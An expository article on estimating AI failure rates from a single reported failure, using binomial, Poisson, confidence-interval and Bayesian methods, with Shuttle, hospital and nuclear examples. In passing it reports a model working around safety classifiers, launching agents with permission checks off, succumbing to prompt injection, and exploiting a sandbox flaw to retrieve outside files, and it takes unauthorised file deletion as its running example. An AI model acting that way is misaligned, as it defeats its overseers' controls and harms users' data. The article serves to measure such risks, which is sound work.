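# How much one observed AI failure says about a claimed failure rate when the number of trials is uncertain

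## One failure, a claimed rate and a count of trials

A failure rate is the probability that a system goes wrong in a single use. Developers of AI systems publish such rates, and users, journalists and outside testers publish accounts of individual failures. How much one such account should lower confidence in a published rate depends on how plausible the rate was beforehand, how many times people used the system, and how the failure came to light.

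Suppose a developer claims that an AI assistant deletes a user's files without permission once in 1,000,000 uses (the *claimed rate*, p0), while a critic suspects that the true figure is one in 10,000 (the *rival rate*, p1). Then somebody reports such a deletion. The rival rate is 100 times the claimed rate, but both are so low that no ordinary user could tell them apart from personal experience.

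The figures in real disclosures are similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) that the company monitored internally, or fewer than one in 10,000. The figure was less than 0.001% for a rarer behaviour, preparing to launch further AI agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic had previously given the same ceiling of 0.01% for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get round its restrictions. These percentages include only the cases that monitoring caught, and they are reported without the number of completions.

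Engineers faced the same problem well before language models. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Feynman added that establishing so low a rate would take an inordinate number of test flights, whereas a much higher rate would produce troubles and near failures within a reasonable number.

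### Refuting "never" and refuting "rarely"

Zerella (2014), in *Karl Popper and Falsificationism*, credits the philosopher Karl Popper with the popular saying that one failed experiment can prove a theory wrong, however many succeeded before it. The saying applies to a developer's claim that the assistant *never* deletes files without permission. If the failure rate is zero, any failure has a probability of zero, so one genuine failure disproves the claim.

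A claim of "once in 1,000,000 uses" is different because it allows for failures, including one on the first use. Even if the true rate were one in a trillion, far lower than any rate the developer has claimed, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses would be about one in 100 million, not zero. A single failure can make a low rate less believable, but it is logically compatible with every rate above zero, except 100% if the system also worked at least once.

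The blog post *First time seeing a rare event* illustrates the change with a two-tailed dog. After thousands of ordinary dogs, the natural estimate of the frequency of two-tailed dogs is zero. When the first one turns up on the Nth observation, the frequency is "certainly not zero", and the estimate jumps to 1/N. For the assistant, one failure in 10,000 uses gives the critic's figure of one in 10,000, and one failure in 1,000,000 uses gives the developer's figure of one in 1,000,000. An estimate from a single event is very rough (frequentist confidence intervals show how rough), but these two are enough to show that a failure report without a count of uses doesn't support either side's figure over the other's.

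### Trials and the expected count

A *trial* is one occasion on which the system could have failed in the way being studied. If the failure is deleting files, a conversation in which the assistant had no access to files is not a trial. The *number of trials*, n, is the denominator of the failure rate. Usage logs tend to contain more entries than trials, so a careful analyst uses the *effective number of trials*, which is the number of entries left after removing duplicates, entries where the system could not have failed this way, and trials where nobody would have noticed a failure.

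A failure rate also applies to a system under particular conditions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested several models on the same prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Three of the models' failure rates stayed about the same across the range, while GPT-OSS 20B failed noticeably less often at higher temperatures. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If the critic counts a deletion that the user had loosely authorised and the developer does not, they are arguing about different rates.

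Multiplying the number of trials, n, by the failure rate, p, gives the *expected count*, np, which is the average number of failures at that rate. The same paper uses this product to forecast failures in service from a measured failure probability and a volume of queries. Challenger broke up on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. The expected count over 25 flights is 0.00025 losses at the managers' rate and 0.25 at the engineers' rate.

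People query language models billions of times every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), so the number of trials can be enormous. If an assistant had one billion trials a day, we would expect 1,000 unauthorised deletions daily at the developer's claimed rate and 100,000 at the critic's. Dorman and Gillman (2026) make the general point in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to observe during testing will occur with some regularity once the public uses a model. At that volume, both parties should have expected the assistant to fail at some point.

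### From the expected count to a probability

An expected count is an average, and the number of failures that actually occur varies around it. To find the probability of a particular number, start with independent trials that all have the same failure probability p. The chance that one specified trial fails and all the others succeed is p × (1 − p)^(n−1). The failure could have fallen on any of the n trials, so the chance of exactly one failure is

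n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

This is a case of the binomial distribution, the standard model for pass/fail data, which Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers, also uses for systems under test. When p is small and n is large, (1 − p)^(n−1) is very nearly exp(−np), where exp stands for the exponential function. The binomial distribution then comes close to the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is (np)^k × exp(−np) / k!. Two cases matter here:

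- the chance of exactly one failure is about np × exp(−np);
- the chance of no failures is about exp(−np), so the chance of at least one is about 1 − exp(−np).

The approximation introduces almost no error. Lucien Le Cam proved that the absolute differences between the exact and approximate probabilities, summed over every possible number of failures, total less than 2np², which is 0.000002 for the claimed rate and a million trials. His theorem also covers trials with unequal failure probabilities, which is more realistic because an assistant is far more likely to fail on some requests than on others. The expected count is then the sum of the separate probabilities, and the Poisson formula still works well if the trials are independent and none of them is very likely to fail.

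With 10,000 trials, the developer's claimed rate gives an expected count of 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 failures. The chance of exactly one failure is 0.01 × exp(−0.01), or about 0.0099, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 0.00995. So if the claim is true, there is roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing a failure in 10,000 trials. With 1,000,000 trials, the expected count rises to 1, the chance of exactly one failure rises to 0.368, and the chance of at least one rises to 0.632, which makes a failure more likely than not. The table also gives the figures for the critic's rate.

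| Trials (n) | Failure rate | Expected count (np) | Exactly one failure | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | claimed, 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00995 |
| 10,000 | rival, 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 1,000,000 | claimed, 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 1,000,000 | rival, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 4 × 10^−42 | almost 1 |

The two middle rows are identical because the Poisson formula contains n and p only as a product. A hundredfold error in the number of trials therefore changes the result as much as a hundredfold error in the failure rate, and the developer and the critic disagree by no more than that.

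Testing the assistant until its failure rate became clear would take more than a million trials, because a million would yield only one failure on average if the developer's claim is true, and one failure settles little. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain repeated sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, a range that includes the developer's figure. One shortcut, described by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, uses the model's internal signals to identify partly written answers that seem likelier to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts sampling effort towards them. Such a method requires access to the model's internals. A member of the public who has read one failure report lacks that access and must reason from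 the report itself.

### Exactly one failure, or at least one

"The assistant failed once" can mean two things. In an *exactly-one report*, somebody checked all n trials and found exactly one failure. In an *at-least-one report*, somebody found a failure, but there may have been others. Most news stories and user complaints are at-least-one reports, since the person who complains has seen only one conversation.

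With 10,000 trials at the claimed rate, the distinction between exactly one failure and at least one hardly matters. Their probabilities, 0.0099 and 0.00995 respectively, differ only by the very small chance of two or more failures. The distinction matters a great deal when the expected count is large. If the critic is right and there were 1,000,000 trials, around 100 failures should have occurred. Finding at least one would then be nearly certain, but finding exactly one after a complete check would be almost impossible, so a report of exactly one would be strong evidence against the critic's claim.

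Both kinds appear in Anthropic's system card. The company tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Its safeguards passed 1,653 of the test runs to an older model, and exactly one attack succeeded in those runs, a rate of 0.06%. Every run had a known outcome, so this is an exactly-one report with a known number of trials, although the rate applies to deliberate attacks, not everyday use.

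The card describes an incident during outside testing much less precisely. An external partner was running Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and Anthropic reported that "in one of thousands of trials" the model exploited a flaw to retrieve files from outside it. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, which changes any estimate of the rate more than fourfold. The number of failures is uncertain too, because elsewhere in the card Anthropic wrote of "isolated cases" involving the final version of the model and a near-final one. When the partner then searched its records, it found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation, and apparently nobody had noticed at the time.

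### Terms for weighing the evidence

The *likelihood* of a failure rate is the probability of what was observed if that rate were true, not the probability that the rate is correct. For a report of exactly one failure in 10,000 trials, the likelihood is 0.0099 for the claimed rate and 0.368 for the rival rate.

How likelihoods can be used depends on how one interprets probability. Botts describes the classical, or frequentist, view, which treats probability as the long-run frequency of an event. On that view, the assistant has one fixed failure rate, and it makes no sense to call the developer's claim 90% probable. One can only ask how surprising the observation would be if the claim were true. The usual measure of surprise is the *p-value*. In *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), the American Statistical Association informally defines it as the probability, under a specified model, of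 a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. Here "more extreme" means more failures, so the p-value is the probability, if the claim is true, of at least as many failures as were seen. After one failure in 10,000 trials, it is 0.00995.

In the Bayesian view, probability expresses belief, so a person can assign a probability to each possible failure rate. The *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign before seeing the failure, and the *posterior* is the set they should hold afterwards. Bayes' rule produces the posterior by weighting the prior by the likelihood.

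A *Bayes factor* compares the claimed failure rate with a rival rate. It is the probability of the observation under the rival rate divided by its probability under the claimed rate. A value above 1 counts against the claim, and a value below 1 supports it. The calculation requires choosing a specific rival rate, but it doesn't need a prior probability for either rate.

### Where the readings divide

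A frequentist and a Bayesian who assume the same rates, trials and kind of report will agree on every number in the table. They disagree about whether to use a prior, and Bayesians disagree about which one. Someone who has seen similar assistants fail about once in 10,000 uses will take the new failure as confirmation. Someone with good reason to trust the developer's testing may put it down to bad luck, and a single failure is often too weak as evidence to make the two agree.

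Every method needs the number of trials, so the difficulty of establishing it affects everyone. The developer usually has logs that the critic lacks. Even an accurate log can be misleading if the assistant had no opportunity to delete anything in most of the recorded trials.

The formulas also hold only if the failure would have come to light in the same way whichever rate was true. An auditor who checks a random sample of conversations roughly meets this condition. It is not met when a tester keeps trying until the AI fails, or when a newspaper prints the one bad conversation its readers sent in and ignores the thousands that went well.

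## The frequentist reading: is one failure surprising if the claim is true?

A frequentist asks how often a test of n trials would produce at least one deletion if the developer were right. If that would rarely happen, a deletion counts against the claim. The calculation doesn't depend on how plausible the claim seemed beforehand, so the developer and the critic can agree on it even if they disagree about that.

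### The p-value and the 51,300-trial threshold

The p-value after one failure is the chance of at least one failure at the claimed rate, which is about

1 − exp(−n × p0).

| Trials (n) | Failures expected under the claim | p-value after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

The tester picks a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the claim if the p-value falls below it. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives n × p0 = −ln(0.95), or 0.0513, so n is about 51,300. After one failure, the tester therefore rejects the developer's claim only if the test had fewer trials than that. *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* gives the same 0.0513 in a table of limits that Garwood took from a 1934 London doctoral thesis.

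The threshold depends heavily on the significance level and the number of failures. At the 1% level it drops to about 10,050 trials, so one failure in 10,000 is only just enough to reject the claim. With two failures, the 5% threshold rises to about 355,000. The threshold is also inversely proportional to the claimed rate. For a ceiling of 0.01%, the figure Anthropic gave for Fable 5.1's workarounds, one failure would be surprising only in a test of fewer than 513 trials.

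A high observed rate does not guarantee a small p-value. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* applies the same kind of calculation to a hospital where 2 of 42 pneumonia patients died, against an expected death rate of 2.06%. If the hospital's true death rate were 2.06%, it would see two or more deaths among 42 patients 21.4% of the time. With 20 deaths among 420 patients, the observed rate would be the same, but the probability of at least that many deaths would be only 0.057%.

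### How often the test goes wrong

The best argument for this reading is that it limits how often a true claim is wrongly rejected. A tester who works at the 5% level will reject a true claim in at most 5% of tests, and less often if the assistant is safer than the developer says. With 10,000 trials, the risk of wrongly rejecting it is 1%. A regulator who tests hundreds of systems can rely on that 5% limit without judging any company's honesty. The guarantee covers the series of tests rather than any one verdict, and Garwood pointed out that nobody can tell in which cases the rule has failed.

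A tester can also plan for the opposite mistake, missing a system that is worse than claimed. Bland calculates in *Detecting a single event* that 229 observations give a 90% chance of seeing at least one occurrence of a 1-in-100 event. By the same method, a 90% chance of seeing a deletion at the critic's rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 23,000 trials. A test of 50,000 trials that rejects the developer's claim after any failure would catch an assistant with the critic's rate 99.3% of the time, and would reject the claim 4.9% of the time when it is true. Judged by its error rates, this is a good test, but if it produces exactly one failure, a Bayes factor can support a different conclusion.

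These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on certifying safety-critical software, discusses a similar frequentist rule for software that has run for a long time without failing. The rule requires that the software never changed during that time, that people used it as they will in future, and that the tester detected every failure. The chapter concludes that the first two conditions make the rule all but inapplicable to most software. AI assistants seem unlikely to meet them either, since developers update them often and users keep finding new uses for them. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping at the first failure changes some of the limits derived below.

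### Two misreadings of the p-value

A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the claim has a 1% chance of being true. Suppose 1,000 developers each claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and a regulator tests each developer's assistant 10,000 times. If 990 assistants meet the claim and the other 10 fail at the critic's rate, about 10 of the 990 and 6 of the 10 will fail at least once. About 61% of the assistants that failed would therefore meet the claim. If only 500 assistants met the claim, that share would be under 2%. One failure has the same p-value in both cases because the formula uses only the claimed rate and the number of trials.

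A large p-value does not support the claim either. One failure in 1,000,000 trials has a p-value of 0.63 under the developer's claim. But if the true rate were 1 in 300,000, more than three times the developer's figure, the same number of trials would still produce one failure or none about 15% of the time. A report of at least one failure in 1,000,000 trials is even weaker evidence, because it rejects neither the claim nor the critic's rate.

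### The interval after one failure

Frequentists address both misreadings by reporting a *confidence interval*, the range of failure rates that remain compatible with the data, instead of a verdict on one rate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly mistake this for a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the one interval they calculated.

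Course notes from McGill University (2015) define the exact interval by two tail probabilities, each 2.5% for a 95% interval. The lower limit is the expected count at which the observed number of failures, or more, would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the expected count at which the observed number, or fewer, would occur 2.5% of the time. Writing m for the expected count, after exactly one failure:

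- the lower limit solves 1 − exp(−m) = 0.025, which gives m = 0.0253;
- the upper limit solves exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, where the left side adds the chances of no failures and of one, and gives m = 5.57.

Dividing the expected counts by the number of trials, n, gives an interval for the failure rate of about 0.025/n to 5.57/n. Public health offices use the same two multipliers when they calculate a rate from a single event, and the *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* lists them as 0.02532 and 5.57164.

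With 10,000 trials, the interval runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. The developer's claimed rate is below this interval, and the critic's rate is inside it. With 1,000,000 trials, the interval runs from about 1 in 39.5 million to 1 in 180,000, so the claimed rate is inside it and the critic's rate is above it.

The upper limit of the interval is 220 times the lower limit for any number of trials, while the developer's and critic's rates differ only by a factor of 100. Both rates therefore fit inside the interval for any test between about 25,300 and 55,700 trials, and one failure cannot distinguish between them. The lower figure is 25,300, rather than the 51,300 from the p-value test, because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end, while the p-value test puts the full 5% at one end. In a test of 30,000 trials, one failure has a p-value of 0.03, which is enough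 to reject the claim at the 5% level, but the 95% interval still contains the claimed rate. Both calculations are valid, so anyone quoting the result should state which convention they used.

The upper limit also requires knowing that there was exactly one failure, because a report of at least one can't rule out any rate as too high. The lower limit holds in either case, since it depends only on the chance of at least one failure. A typical news story about an AI failure establishes only that at least one occurred, so it can show that a claimed rate is too low, given the number of trials, but it can't set an upper limit on the true rate.

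Real tests of language models leave similarly wide ranges. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found one safety failure in 72 cases with one set-up and six in 72 with another. The exact confidence interval for the first set-up's failure rate runs from about 0.04% to 7.5%. *PresenceBench* treats the difference between the set-ups (p = 0.116) as a hypothesis for further testing and does not claim that either was safer.

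### No failures: the rule of three

A developer's claim often comes from a test with no failures. Setting the chance of no failures, exp(−np), equal to 0.05 gives a p of almost exactly 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this *rule of three* well known to doctors in 1983. According to the version quoted in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), if none of n patients shows an event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3 in n.

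Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. The same arithmetic applies to AI safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no harmful answers to 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and that none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. The rule slightly overstates the limit in very small tests. For the 20 components in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), none of which produced a false alarm, it would give 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

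A record with no failures can look more reassuring than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, but the upper limit on the rate of serious reactions was still 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent.

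The table compares the limits after no failures and after exactly one.

| Result of n trials | One-sided 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 3.00/n | 0 to 3.69/n |
| Exactly one failure | 4.74/n | 0.025/n to 5.57/n |

The first failure raises the one-sided upper limit by 58%, from 3.00/n to 4.74/n. Comparing 3.00/n with 5.57/n mixes a one-sided limit with a two-sided one and overstates the rise as 86%. The change in the lower limit matters more for the developer's claim. Before the failure, the data were compatible with every low rate, including zero. The failure rules out zero and, if the test is small enough, the claimed rate too.

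A developer can also use the upper limit to work out how many trials it would take to support the claim in the frequentist sense. To bring the one-sided limit down to 1 in 1,000,000, the assistant would have to complete about 3 million trials without a failure, or 4.74 million with exactly one. A million trials without a failure would only bring the limit down to 1 in 333,000.

Drug regulators use the rule of three even after a failure has appeared. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance for side effects discovered only once a drug is on sale. The guidance is to estimate their frequency as 3/n, where n is the number of people studied, rather than use the rate at which doctors and patients report them. Similarly, if a user reports a deletion that never occurred in 10,000 test runs, an AI developer could quote an upper limit of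 3 in 10,000. This method can make a side effect appear more common than it is, according to the review, but it avoids dividing an incomplete count of failures by a guess at the number of uses.

### Which formula to use

Recent advice on evaluating language models differs over which formula for the interval is best. The textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages from large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions and found that the textbook intervals contained the true value too rarely. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

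Their warning concerns tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but a larger test doesn't solve the problem when failures are rare, because the approximation depends on the number of failures, not just the number of trials. After one failure in n trials, the textbook formula gives a range of −0.96/n to 2.96/n, even when n is a million. That range includes negative rates, which are impossible, and zero, which the observed failure rules out.

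Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, another approximation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass/fail results. This looks like poor advice for judging a rare-failure claim after one failure. When failures are rare, the Wilson limits are very close to 0.18/n and 5.66/n, which McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives for one event. The upper limit barely differs from the exact one, but the lower limit is seven times as high. After one failure in 150,000 trials, the Wilson interval would exclude the developer's claim, although 14% of such tests would have at least one failure if the claim were true. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation was unlikely to expose this weakness because it drew true success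 rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so hardly any of its systems failed as rarely as the assistant is supposed to.

The exact interval has the opposite problem. McMaster University shows that it always captures the true value more than 95% of the time, because failures come in whole numbers and the error rate cannot be set at exactly 5%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same guarantee and also finds the interval overly cautious. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) nevertheless advised doctors to use exact limits when a study finds few or no adverse events, and Kaur now asks AI laboratories to publish them. A somewhat wider interval is worth accepting when deciding whether to call a developer's claim false, because it protects against wrongly rejecting the claim.

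### Acting on an interval

An interval can be correct and still too wide to guide a decision. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a screening test for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies had all tested negative when Smith's daughter tested positive. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, for which the rule of three gave an interval from zero to 3 in 13,000. That chance was 100% at the bottom of the interval and only 1.7% at the top.

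Smith and colleagues objected that such a broad range gives a worried family very little information. Winkler and colleagues added that people choose the upper limit to be cautious, but that it was not cautious here because a high false-positive rate made the disorder look unlikely. Follow-up tests found that Casey was healthy. A frequentist can fairly reply that 13,000 tests could establish no more than the reported interval, and that narrowing it would have required more tests or outside knowledge of how the screening worked. But Casey's doctors could not wait for thousands more births, and the interval gave them no reason to treat any false-positive rate inside it as more likely than another.

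## The Bayesian reading: how far one failure moves an estimate

A Bayesian prior gives each possible failure rate a weight, which a confidence interval does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the observed results at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The average of the resulting distribution, the *posterior mean*, is also the probability that the next trial will fail, given what the person now knows. People disagree about where the prior should come from, but the developer and the critic can use the same arithmetic with different priors.

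### Updating a Gamma prior

The Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a small failure rate. It has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at a rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × exp(−bp), and its mean is a/b. Updating it after exactly one failure in n trials takes three steps.

1. The Poisson formula gives the likelihood of the rate p as np × exp(−np).
2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives p^(a−1) × exp(−bp) × np × exp(−np), which is proportional to p^a × exp(−(b + n)p). The factor n is the same for every rate, so it disappears in the rescaling.
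3. This is another Gamma distribution, with a + 1 in place of a and b + n in place of b.

After one failure in n trials, a Gamma(a, b) prior on the failure rate becomes a Gamma(a + 1, b + n) posterior, and the mean goes from a/b to (a + 1)/(b + n). The prior is *conjugate*, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family.

The two numbers act as the record of an imaginary earlier test with a failures in b trials, and the real test adds to that record. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) treats b as a measure of confidence. If two people expect the same failure rate, the one with the larger b will need more evidence to change their mind.

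The Beta distribution works the same way with the exact binomial formula. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the likelihood of one failure in n trials is proportional to p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Multiplying the two turns Beta(α, β) into Beta(α + 1, β + n − 1), which has a mean of (α + 1)/(α + β + n). For rates as low as the assistant's, the Beta and Gamma versions give almost identical results.

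*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Beta version as a simplified "textbook" model for a single type of task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies this model to AI agents' failures, repeats the calculation with a range of priors, and reports how much the answer changes.

The simplest Beta prior is the uniform one, Beta(1, 1), under which every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that with this prior, after one failure in n trials, the next trial has an n/(n + 2) chance of success. For 10,000 trials, the chance of failure on the next one is 2 in 10,002, or about 1 in 5,000. That is twice the observed frequency and 200 times the developer's claimed rate. The figure is this high partly because, under the uniform prior, the assistant's expected failure rate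 is 50% before any trials.

### The break-even number of trials

One failure can raise or lower the estimated rate, depending on the number of trials. The mean rises if

(a + 1)/(b + n) > a/b.

Both denominators are positive, so multiplying through gives b(a + 1) > a(b + n). Subtracting ab from each side leaves b > an, or n < b/a. By the same steps, the mean falls if n is greater than b/a and doesn't change if they are equal. Since the prior mean is a/b, the break-even number of trials is one divided by the prior mean. For anyone who expects the assistant to fail once in 1,000,000 uses, that number is 1,000,000, however strongly they hold that expectation. The Beta version has the same break-even point.

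The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency:

(a + 1)/(b + n) = [b/(b + n)] × (a/b) + [n/(b + n)] × (1/n).

The estimate therefore always moves towards 1/n, rising if 1/n is above the prior mean and falling if it is below. The strength of the prior determines only how far the estimate moves. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, proved that this averaging holds for a wide class of standard models, with weights proportional to a "prior sample size" (b in the Gamma case) and the actual sample size.

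They also showed that, under certain conditions, only conjugate priors average in this way. Other priors can have a different break-even point. For example, if a person considers only two possible rates, the developer's and the critic's, one failure raises the estimate only if it occurred in fewer than about 46,500 trials, whatever the prior mean.

### A weak prior and a strong prior

Suppose two people both expect one deletion in 1,000,000 uses. The first has a weak prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 500,000, and the second has a strong prior, with a = 10 and b = 10,000,000, perhaps from seeing extensive records of very similar assistants. The table shows how their estimates change after exactly one failure. It also shows the probability each person gives to the developer's claim, taken to mean that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000,000.

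| Evidence | Mean per million, weak prior | Mean per million, strong prior | Claim true, weak prior | Claim true, strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 68% | 54% |
| One failure in 10,000 trials | 2.9 | 1.1 | 20% | 42% |
| One failure in 1,000,000 trials | 1.0 | 1.0 | 61% | 54% |
| One failure in 10,000,000 trials | 0.14 | 0.55 | over 99.9% | 99% |

After one failure in 10,000 trials, the first person's estimate nearly triples and the second person's rises by a tenth, although the p-value is 0.01 for both. Neither estimate comes close to the critic's rate of 100 per million, because both priors made such a high rate very unlikely.

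At the break-even point the means stay the same, but the first person's distribution narrows. Its standard deviation falls from 1.4 per million under the weak prior to 0.8 after the update, and the probability that the claim is true drops slightly, from 68% to 61%. The weak prior put a lot of probability on rates very close to zero. The failure made those rates less believable, and the million trials made very high rates less believable too.

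When a test with one failure lowers the estimated failure rate, the successes are responsible. In 10,000,000 trials, the successes alone would lower the weak prior's mean from 1 to about 0.048 per million, and the failure then triples it to 0.14. With the strong prior, the successes lower the mean to 0.5 and the failure raises it to 0.55. Someone who has already counted the successes should therefore always raise their estimate when they learn of the failure. The break-even point applies to someone who learns the result of the whole test at once.

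The failure itself multiplies the mean by 1 + 1/a. The mean cannot rise by more than this factor, because adding trials can only lower the estimate. Even if the assistant deleted somebody's files on its first use, the weak prior's mean would at most triple, and the strong prior's would rise by at most 10%.

### At-least-one reports

The break-even result holds only when the report is of exactly one failure. If the report is of at least one failure, the likelihood is 1 − exp(−np), which increases with p. Such a report is therefore evidence for higher rates over lower ones, whatever the number of trials, and it cannot lower the posterior mean under any prior.

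The difference is small at 10,000 trials, where an at-least-one report raises the weak prior's mean to 2.97 per million and an exactly-one report raises it to 2.94. At 10,000,000 trials, an exactly-one report lowers the mean to 0.14, while an at-least-one report raises it to 1.27. As the number of trials grows further, the mean after an at-least-one report drifts back towards 1, because at least one failure becomes almost certain at nearly every rate to which the prior gives appreciable probability. A developer who responds to a news story by pointing to ten million uses can fairly say that the story proves little, but would need to have checked those uses for other deletions to say that it makes the assistant look safer.

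### Two nuclear examples

Engineers have long used these updates to assess nuclear power stations. *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Kelly and Smith, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses an industry-wide prior for how often a reactor loses power from the grid. The prior is a Gamma distribution with a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 years, which gives a mean of 0.036 losses a year. One loss in 9.2 years of operation raises the mean to 0.049. One loss in about 28 years would leave the mean unchanged, and one in 40 years would lower it.

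Their second update concerns the emergency diesel generators that start when grid power fails. The prior, which reflects the industry's experience, is Beta(0.957, 190), and one failure in 75 attempts to start raises the estimated failure probability from 0.0050 to 0.0074. The plant's record alone gives 1 in 75, or 0.0133, but the prior pulls the estimate well below that.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how much the 2011 Fukushima disaster should raise the estimated rate of core meltdowns. They counted it as one accident, although three reactors melted down. For one prior, they assumed a rate of one accident in 3,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), based on the upper bound in a US safety study. Nine earlier meltdowns had raised the parameter a from 1 to 10, so a tenth could raise the estimated rate by no more than 10%. After allowing for the extra year of operation by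 the world's reactors, they found an increase of about 7%.

The authors considered this figure misleading because the calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that the rate has stayed the same since the 1950s, whereas their data suggested that reactors had become much safer. In their own model, which lets the rate change over time, Fukushima increased the estimated risk for the following year tenfold. The choice between a fixed and a changing rate mattered far more here than the choice of prior. The same concern applies to AI assistants, which developers update often.

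### When the prior allows a rate of zero

A Gamma or Beta prior assigns zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. It can put most of its probability on rates as low as one in a trillion, but it is continuous, so any single rate has zero probability. Someone who thinks the assistant may be *incapable* of deleting files without permission needs a different prior.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, build a prior by assigning some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreading the rest over positive rates. This is useful because software without the relevant faults will never fail in that way, however long people use it. For a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, a 90% probability of having no faults gives at least a 90% chance of a lifetime without failure. To reach the same confidence from the failure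 rate alone, an engineer would have to show that the rate was no higher than about 1 failure in 100,000 demands.

Such a prior is reasonable only for some systems. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think a high probability of perfection is plausible for a very simple program that experts have checked thoroughly, or for a narrow type of failure that a formal proof rules out. They consider the probability of perfection negligible for large commercial products such as word processors. An AI assistant that can delete files looks more like those large products. But if its developer had put it behind a separate program that blocked every deletion the user hadn't confirmed, a person might reasonably give some probability to a failure rate of zero.

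Suppose that person is 90% sure the block is perfect. For the case where it is not, they use a Gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50,000, which has a mean of 10 per million. Their overall expected failure rate is 10% of that, or 1 per million, the same as under the two earlier priors.

Their confidence in the block grows as the assistant keeps working, and reaches about 98% after 1,000,000 trials without a failure. One genuine failure then removes the whole lump, just as it disproves a claim of "never". No number of later successes can bring it back, since Bayes' rule can only rescale what remains. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a failure also has a lasting effect on forecasts. A long enough record with no failures can raise the predicted chance of surviving a fixed number of future demands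 towards 100%, but after a failure their cautious forecast levels off at a lower value.

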